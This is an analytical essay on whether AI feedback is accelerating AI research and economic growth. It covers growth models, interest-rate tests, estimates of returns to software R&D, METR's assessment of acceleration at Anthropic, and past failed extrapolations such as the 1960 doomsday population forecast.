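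According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), US growth in 2025 was stronger than expected, and investment in computing and AI gave demand exceptional support. But building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the AI it later runs makes anyone more productive. Testing productivity growth therefore requires data from when the centres are in use, and several years of it, because productivity fluctuates with the business cycle.

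Growth of a few percent is far below the 20 percent threshold. Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth are also modest. *AI worsens climate change* cites a forecast that AI will raise world output by up to 4 percent over the next decade, or about 0.4 percentage points of growth a year.

Investment has changed most, but the test concerns the stock of capital, which changes slowly. Spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's price series reached $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about $240 billion at an annual rate. If a country with $70 trillion of private capital bought all of these chips, information capital's share would rise by roughly a third of a percentage point a year, and by less after subtracting the old chips it scrapped.

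At that constant rate, information capital would take well over a century to dominate. If purchases instead doubled every year and other capital stayed the same, information capital would make up 80 percent of the total after about ten years. The last year's purchases alone would cost about as much as the world now produces in a year. A straight-line projection of the share is therefore a poor guide to an exponential investment boom, but the boom could not last that long unless output also grew explosively.

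### How AI revenue can multiply without moving output

Revenue has the same problem because it starts from a small base. In the example below, AI revenue starts at $20 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. All AI revenue counts as additional output.

| Year | AI revenue, billions | AI's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy |
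|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | 0.07% | – |
| 1 | $60 | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 | $180 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | $540 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | $1,620 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 5 | $4,860 | 12.8% | 11.4% |

Suppose AI revenue starts as a small share of the economy and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows at a constant rate. After two years, AI revenue has grown ninefold, but the economy's annual growth rate has risen by less than half a percentage point. After five years, the whole economy is growing by more than 11 percent a year. Total growth rises because AI becomes a larger share of the economy, and if the pattern continued, total output would approach an ordinary exponential that triples every year. A few years of rising output growth would therefore not show that growth is superexponential in the strict sense.

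The example exaggerates the effect, because much AI revenue is not additional output. When a law firm pays $1 million for an AI service and produces the same legal work as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP goes up and the law firm's goes down. GDP rises only if the firm does more or better work, or if the people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Data-centre spending adds less to GDP than to investment when some of the equipment is imported, because GDP counts only what a country produces and statisticians therefore subtract imports. If an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment, investment rises by $10 billion but output by only $4 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* forecasts that the finished centres will earn revenue that adds to GDP on a scale comparable to the cost of building them. The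 effect on GDP would then continue after the construction boom, but it would be a one-off increase in the level of output unless AI also raised growth elsewhere.

AI revenue is still a useful early indicator. It shows what customers will pay for and can reveal rapid adoption years before national accounts do, but it can't show whether the economy as a whole is accelerating.

### Ten thousand years of growth

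Economists have to look back well beyond the last 150 years for evidence that whole economies can accelerate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate over those 150 years, whereas growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years.

Kremer's population model explains how that could happen. Land is fixed, so adding people lowers output per person. Suppose output is A × √P, where A is now the general level of technology and P is population, so output per person is A/√P. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until output per person falls back to subsistence. Population therefore grows in proportion to A², and its growth rate is twice that of technology. The model also assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something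 everyone can use, so technology's growth rate is proportional to P. This makes population's growth rate proportional to population itself, so population follows a hyperbola.

Kremer also compared isolated regions, a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached the others, and they had. This supports the model but does not confirm its exact equation, because there were few regions and they differed in many ways.

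The feedback has since broken down. In 1960, the world had about three billion people, and its population was growing by roughly 2 percent a year. A forecast that year extrapolated the hyperbola to a date in 2026. At today's population of over eight billion, the hyperbola would imply annual growth of more than 5 percent. Actual growth is about 1 percent, because richer families now have fewer children.

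In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a related model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the expected growth rate rises with output, but random shocks also push growth up and down. A century of favorable shocks raises output, and so speeds up growth in later centuries too. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories and a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047.

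Growth in recent decades has been slower than Roodman's fitted model predicts. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that this matters more than the model allows, because it treats each period's shock as independent. In practice, slow periods tend to follow slow periods, so the participant would add at least 20 to 40 years to the model's date. The same participant suspects that population growth drove the historical acceleration, in which case the acceleration will not simply resume. Another participant notes that Roodman fits a single series without specifying much of a mechanism, while Nordhaus assumes a detailed one, so neither result is obviously more trustworthy.

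Hanson proposed a different reading in 2000, in which growth went through three exponential eras. In his rounded figures, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 1,000 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. Viewed together, the eras look like smooth acceleration, as a succession of hardware technologies does. If another era followed with a similar jump in speed, output might double within days or weeks. Hanson called the evidence for this weak because the forecast extrapolates from two transitions.

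| | Kremer | Roodman | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming era | Growth rises with population | Growth rises with output, plus chance | Growth is roughly constant |
| Industrial Revolution | Later part of the same curve | Later part of the same curve, with favourable shocks | Start of a new era |
| Slowdown since about 1970 | Richer families have fewer children | Unfavourable shocks, or a missing factor | Growth settles at the era's steady rate |
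| Future | No explosion without a new feedback | Explosion likely this century | Possible jump to a much faster exponential |

Population data from the farming era are too poor to show whether growth followed a hyperbola or separate exponentials, although this period should distinguish the two. Published estimates collected by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500. Whether growth sped up or slowed down after AD 1 depends on which estimate is used for that year. If the population was 170 million, growth rose from 0.03 to 0.05 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.06 to 0.08 percent a year over the next 1,500 years. If it was 400 million, annual growth fell from about 0.04 to 0.06 percent to 0.02 percent or less.

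Estimates of ancient output are even less certain. Researchers mostly calculate them by multiplying estimated population by an assumed income close to subsistence, so a fit to output partly repeats the fit to population. Growth is certainly much faster now than in ancient times, but it's uncertain how the rate changed in between.

Davidson concludes that the historical record makes explosive growth more plausible if AI that could replace human labour arrives, but contains no information about when that will be. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, all of which raised output again. When birth rates declined, higher output stopped leading to more people. AI could fill the role of those extra people, because a richer economy can build more computers to run it.

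### What long-term interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a test that does not have to wait for output to change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would already be high. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. Lenders would demand a higher return in both cases. The standard formula is:

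real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here ρ is impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30 percent after 20 years, the average rate on a 30-year bond would be about 12 percent.

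In 2023, real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test is much less sensitive to smaller probabilities. If investors gave the same jump in growth a 10 percent chance, the 30-year rate in this example would be only 3.3 percent, and even a 50 percent chance would raise it only to 5.1 percent. This is because a bond is worth most to people in futures where they stay relatively poor, so its price depends mostly on those futures. A 10 percent chance of extinction over the 30 years would also add only about a third of a percentage point. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but they are compatible with investors giving it a substantial minority chance.

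Rates have moved since then, but not in a way that clearly indicates how much growth investors expect. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets might finally be adjusting to plans for AI spending, though oil prices had also pushed up inflation. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the investment manager PIMCO, found that long-term yields had tended to fall around major AI news and model releases since 2023. Government policy also affects rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a Federal Reserve governor's argument that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing the natural rate of interest down strongly.

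Theorists also disagree about whether expecting faster growth would raise or lower real interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brought new goods worth saving for, such as life-extending treatments, people might want to save more even though they expected to be rich. Nordhaus wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but this conflicts with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more every year.

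*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents a stronger challenge, using a model in which people differ from one another. Growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Average growth does not reliably predict the demand for safe savings if the gains go mainly to some people while others fear losing their wages. The extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe assets also rises, from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Expectations of explosive growth could therefore widen the gap between returns on shares and bonds while bond yields stay low.

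## Finding out whether AI feedback caused an acceleration

Neither economic output nor interest rates have clearly responded to AI, so any claim that an explosion has begun depends on the measures of capability, which began rising faster in 2024 and, at Anthropic, again in late 2025. This does not by itself show that AI feedback caused the acceleration, because more money, more researchers or a new training method can each speed up progress without AI systems doing any research.

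When research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency is proportional to research input raised to the power r, where r is the returns to research. If r is 1.2 and research input doubles every year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.2 ≈ 2.3 a year. If a wave of investment makes research input triple every year instead, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^1.2 ≈ 3.7 a year. Efficiency's doubling time then falls from 10 months to 6.3 months without any AI feedback.

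The change might look gradual rather than like a kink, because growth in Jones's equation adjusts slowly to its inputs. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, which give r = 1.2, the doubling time would be 8.2 months one year after the investment wave began, 7.3 months after two years and 6.8 months after three. Someone fitting curves to data from those years could easily choose a superexponential one.

If feedback caused the acceleration, AI's contribution to research should rise first. Then, after about as long as it takes to develop a new model, progress per unit of human labour and computing power should accelerate, so that growth exceeds what those inputs predict. In the example, efficiency is predicted to rise 3.7-fold when people and computing power triple every year. If it rose sixfold instead, it would be growing 1.36 times as fast as predicted, and AI might explain the excess. The table shows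 how the rival causes differ.

| Cause | What rises before progress speeds up | Progress compared with what human labour and computing power predict |
|---|---|---|
| More money for computing | Computing budgets | No faster |
| More researchers | Headcount | No faster |
| New training method | Use of the method | Faster until the method's gains run out |
| AI assistance | AI's contribution to research | Faster while AI keeps improving |
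| Self-sustaining feedback | AI's contribution to research | Keeps accelerating even if human labour and computing power stop growing |

### The timing of the two bends

The bend in the ECI around April 2024 seems to have come too early for AI assistance to explain it. Models released that spring came from research done mostly in 2023. Anthropic did not launch its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025. Even then, Cunningham and colleagues note, estimates of how much AI helped with engineering were not conclusively above zero. An influential 2025 trial found that AI made software developers less productive.

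The timing argument has gaps. The bend may really have come in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, although that is still before Claude Code. AI can also improve its successors without making anyone program faster. Forethought points out that language models already generated training data for other models, and that several AI researchers thought the autocomplete tool Copilot had doubled their programming productivity. The productivity reports are anecdotal. The timing argument is therefore good evidence that AI didn't do much of the research behind the 2024 bend, but weaker evidence that AI didn't contribute by generating training data.

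Reasoning models are a simpler explanation. To train them, companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which had previously used little computing power. If a method starts at 1 percent of training compute, its compute can grow much faster than the total for a while. Once it makes up a large share, its growth has to slow to the pace of the total, and the acceleration may end.

The order of events fits feedback better in October 2025, when researchers had been using coding agents for months. After the release of Claude Mythos in 2026, Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought it was too early to tell. Stronger evidence came by November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Infobae, METR is confident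 that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80 percent of it to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times what it was.

METR acknowledges that the 80 percent is a guess. Ruling out training compute leaves other possible causes, since staff numbers, computing power for experiments, and data could all have grown faster. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that disclosing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, but accepted that the redactions make METR's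 work harder to check. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

### How much progress a doubling of research brings

Estimates of r offer a way to judge the strength of the feedback before AI does all the research. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents estimates by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who measured research input by the number of tests that developers run on proposed changes. Developers also record the Elo points each update gains. Because the relation between Elo and computing time is known for Stockfish, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could convert those points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain.

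Their estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, which is mostly below the threshold of 1 but includes it.

For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement, which they compared with growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and updated it on effectively a single data point. The median estimate of r exceeded 1 in all four cases, but the difference was never statistically significant. Forethought gives the individual values and adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median efficiency of these algorithms on large problems grew by 28 percent a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent.

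| Domain | Measure of research input | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 (90 percent interval 0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Publishing authors | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | US programmers and graduates | About 4 |
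| Whole US economy | Research effort | 0.25–0.32 |

Several of these figures measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback model depends on how much the compute needed to run a digital researcher falls. The computer vision figure measures the fall in compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the fall in data needed. Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best, but research on a chess program may be the least like research on language models.

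Forethought raises the estimates of r to between 1 and 4. It argues that efficiency gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning multiply those from better training, that software also gives models new abilities, and that each of these effects might double r. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed amount of hardware. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. Ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last at r = 0.5 and about 30 percent less time at r = 2, so the range allows progress to either slow down or accelerate.

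*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* offers a way to base the second adjustment on data. It estimates the contribution of new abilities separately, by dividing the growth rate of AI's capability at research tasks by the growth rate of research inputs. This would be better than simply doubling r, but it requires a reliable record of which research tasks AI could do and when.

Estimates of r for language models also depend on the measure of progress used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples every year and collect estimates of how fast algorithms improve. An estimate of threefold a year for the first stage of training gives r = 1. Two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, would give r = 1.1 and r = 2.1. Progress of 1.5-fold a year, which another study found for small models, would give only r = 0.4. Uncertainty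 about past progress is therefore enough to change the forecast, even under the same model.

### Whether experiments limit the feedback

Computing power for experiments is a large input to research, and researchers had more of it each year, which complicates every estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

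Suppose that every year efficiency triples, the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold and computing power for experiments triples. Counting only researchers gives r = ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 2.7. If people and computing power matter equally, research input grows by a factor of √(1.5 × 3), or about 2.1, and r is about 1.5.

If AI replaces the researchers and computing power stays fixed, doubling efficiency doubles the digital workforce but raises total research input only by a factor of √2, because the number of experiments stays the same. Each doubling of the workforce then yields about 0.73 further doublings of efficiency, so progress slows. But if more efficient software also halves the computing power each experiment needs, the company can run twice as many experiments, and research input doubles. The yield then returns to about 1.5, and progress accelerates.

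Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments are informative. Forethought expects they often will be. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Digital researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on methods that need little computing power, such as better scaffolds.

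There is some evidence on the other side. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a study by Hans Gundlach and others that found training algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips, however much research AI does.

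One possible, less restrictive explanation of the finding is that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to train them, and would have found other methods if computing power had stopped growing. It is hard to tell from past data which explanation is right, because computing power never stopped growing.

Attempts to measure directly how well labour can replace computing power have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly vary how much of each their research teams get. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

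Even with enough computing power, a larger workforce may not help much if some steps can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this objection to inferring an explosion from historical growth rates. Those rates come from a workforce that grew over years, while automation could multiply it almost at once. A million researchers might finish the work that can be done in parallel, then all have to wait for the same few experiments.

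METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so outsiders cannot check it against the theoretical arguments.

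### Feedback across several industries

Software research might pass the threshold only in combination with other industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

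A simplified case with two sectors shows how the strengths combine. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the rate of improvement in software by 0.7 percent and in chips by 0.4 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips raises the rate in chips by 0.7 percent and in software by 0.4 percent. With chips held fixed, the returns exponent for software is 0.7, so growth is slower than exponential. When both improve together, the exponent is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so growth is faster than exponential. For larger networks, the combined strength is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these percentages, and it must again exceed 1 for growth to be faster than exponential.

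In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

Much of the argument depends on that condition, because how fast automation will advance is disputed. The result is also a forecast of what full automation of software research would do, so it cannot show that AI caused the bends of 2024 and 2025. For testing, it is a reason to keep records for several sectors at once, since a researcher who studies software alone could measure an exponent of 0.7 and wrongly rule out an explosion.

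Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are rough judgements by people who work on such models. They suggest that the software loop, which is the fastest, is the least likely to sustain acceleration.

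The economic channel is currently hard to observe. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets come largely from investors, who are paying for expected progress. Spending can therefore accelerate before AI has produced the revenue to fund it, whereas in the model the revenue comes first.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues also make visibility into the automation of AI research their first priority. Cunningham and colleagues say it would be most useful to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

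Companies have published little of this. Most available figures are self-reported, either by a company or by its employees.

| Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported by workers in a METR survey |
| Productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Self-reported by Anthropic staff |
| Productivity gain with Anthropic's best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Self-reported by Anthropic staff in informal polls and interviews |
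| Code merged per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which the model beat human researchers | 50 percent for 2025 models, 64 percent in April 2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models | Up 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | Self-reported by OpenAI |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours completed without help | 13 percent in March 2026, 35 percent in October | Self-reported by OpenAI |

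All these figures suggest that AI's contribution is rising, which is the first half of the pattern that would indicate feedback, but they are much weaker evidence of how large that contribution is. The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's figure could mean that a share went from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Lines of code measure volume, and an AI system can easily write more lines than a task requires.

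The productivity figures come from people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, if coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and becomes four times as fast, the project takes 60 + 10 = 70 percent of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.4.

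The measures also disagree on how independent AI has become. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and that fully autonomous contributions still play a small part. Similarly, on OpenAI's own tasks, its agents still fail at most of those that would take a person more than two hours.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable, includes a formal test for acceleration caused by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the policy in force since July. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible, rather than faster growth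 in computing power or other inputs.

In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

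METR's estimate of 1.9 is compatible with either answer, since its interval includes 2. If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But the policy also counts progress that the company expects, so a company that foresees further acceleration could meet the threshold before its scores show a doubling.

The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which guards against comparing a boom with an unusually slow year. But METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and researchers had coding agents for the last eight months of that period. If AI had already raised the baseline, the ratio understates AI's total effect.

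### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even a doubling caused entirely by AI could be a kink, so a separate test is whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour and computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient algorithms.

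They set the first number at 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice the research effort of the one before. For the third, they use the ECI, which rises by about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if each 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which works out to roughly 15 percent more effort per point.

The second number is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported for a comparable model, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Doubling efficiency would then increase research effort by only about 48 percent, but the next doubling needs a 100 percent increase.

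Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and changing its inputs can move the answer in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to work that people do. If salaries make up a third of research costs, in line with one estimate they cite for training models, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 1.6 times. That is 3 percent per point, a fifth of the threshold for the feedback. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the original 9 percent would exceed it.

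Their paper also calculates the same number in a second way, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of it. An older study puts this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI before the feedback sustained itself, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI, although disclosing it would reveal little about how its models work.

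A result below the threshold is consistent with METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. Let x be the product of the three numbers. If x is one half, each gain in capability leads to further gains half as large, a quarter as large, and so on, bringing the total to twice the original gain. More generally, the equations imply that if outside inputs keep growing steadily and x stays below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of capability growth by 1/(1 − x). An x of only one half would therefore double the pace, and progress would then stay exponential at the faster rate.

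Whether x stays constant matters more than its present value. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cotra warns in a post's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Such compounding requires x to rise above 1.

### Naam's objection

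The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, lists the main reasons: AI can automate only short stretches of research, diminishing returns make each gain in capability less valuable, further acceleration would require exponentially more computing power and money, and there was no sign yet that progress had sped up.

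The last point provides the most useful test. If automation has risen greatly and the rate of progress has not, then automation has had little effect on progress, however impressive it looks to the people using it. Evidence that AI feedback caused an acceleration must therefore include a rise in the rate of progress as well as in automation.

Naam wrote in September 2026, before METR published its results for Anthropic's unreleased models. He estimated that the feedback was five to ten times too weak. If that means an x of 0.1 to 0.2, the feedback would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 percent. METR's interval starts at a 50 percent speed-up, so the feedback at Anthropic is stronger than Naam estimated unless other causes explain most of the acceleration. His argument still applies to the rest of the industry, which no comparable investigation has covered.

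Noahpinion describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Rising costs do not rule out feedback, because AI can add to research effort even while each discovery takes more of it. But some of the acceleration came from higher spending, and an estimate of AI's effect has to subtract that part.

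The two sides also disagree about what AI systems will find when they do more research. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has advanced by persistently trying many easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model in which AI systems optimising an algorithm quickly use up the improvements within their reach. Both could be right for a time, since making the easy improvements quickly produces a burst of progress and then a slowdown. If this happened at Anthropic, the company's pace should fall back towards its earlier rate even as AI does more of the research. If the feedback is strengthening, the pace should keep rising even without faster growth in staff or computing power.

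## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Predicting whether Anthropic's pace will keep rising means extrapolating a curve, which people have done for decades. If a past forecast gave a quantity for a date, its error is the predicted value divided by the actual one, so predicting twice the actual value is as wrong as predicting half of it. If it gave a date for an event, its error is the number of years between the predicted and actual dates.

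### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The 1960 forecast of infinite population came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They argued that animals in a crowded population compete, but people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

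N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The growth rate is almost exactly proportional to N, so the returns exponent p is about 2. The formula typically missed the estimates by 7 percent. The fraction 0.87 puts the asymptote in mid-November, and the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

The table compares the formula with the actual population and with an exponential that starts at three billion people in 1960 and grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at the time.

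| Middle of the year | Actual population, billions | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.0 (10% too low) | 4.5 (about right) |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 7.0 (14% too high) | 6.6 (7% too high) |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 11.2 (1.6 times too high) | 8.1 (15% too high) |
| 2026 | 8.3 | About 480 (58 times too high) | 11.1 (34% too high) |

The hyperbola did well for more than three decades. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many demographers' projections of world population. The United Nations did better for 1980, however. In 1968 it projected a population of 4.46 billion, and the actual number was 4.44 billion, according to Our World in Data. The hyperbola's figure for that year was more than 400 million too low.

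At first the population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was holding up well.

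The growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. The formula sets annual growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so growth should have risen from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 10 percent in 2017. Actual growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a few years after 1960, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Goes Up…* (2021), and then began to fall. By 1980 at the latest, the population was growing more slowly than the formula predicted. But because it had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s, the total did not fall below the curve until the mid-1990s.

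Population also responds slowly to falling birth rates. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports that the average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. The population keeps growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought their forecast was safe because it extended a 2,000-year record by only about 4 percent. They calculated that the same method would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and that their own prediction was accurate to within about ten. But on a hyperbola, population doubles infinitely many times in that last 4 percent. Their margin of error also covered only the date of the asymptote, on the assumption that population would keep following a hyperbola, which it did not.

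The United Nations put the world population at about 8.3 billion in mid-2026. The US Census Bureau projected 8.2 billion for July, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). Growth of less than 1 percent a year adds about 25 million people between July and 13 November, too few to change either rounded figure.

### Moore and Kurzweil

Gordon Moore made his first forecast in 1965 from only a few years of data. The most economical chips then had about 60 components, and he expected that number to double every year, reaching about 65,000 by 1975. He later counted nine doublings in that decade instead of ten, so the thousandfold increase he forecast was about twice the actual increase.

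MIT News gives the 1965 forecast as a doubling every 18 months, which is a popular later version. That rate implies a hundredfold increase in ten years rather than the thousandfold increase originally forecast. Evaluators should therefore score forecasts on their original wording, since a small change in the doubling time can change the predicted increase tenfold.

In 1975 Moore predicted that growth in transistors per chip would slow to one doubling every two years. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors, and doubling every two years would have brought this to 59 million by 2000. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million, so the forecast was about 1.4 times too high over 22 years. A forecast at the old rate of one doubling a year would have been almost 3,000 times too high. Moore expected the slowdown because designers had already removed most of the wasted space on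 a chip and could gain little more that way.

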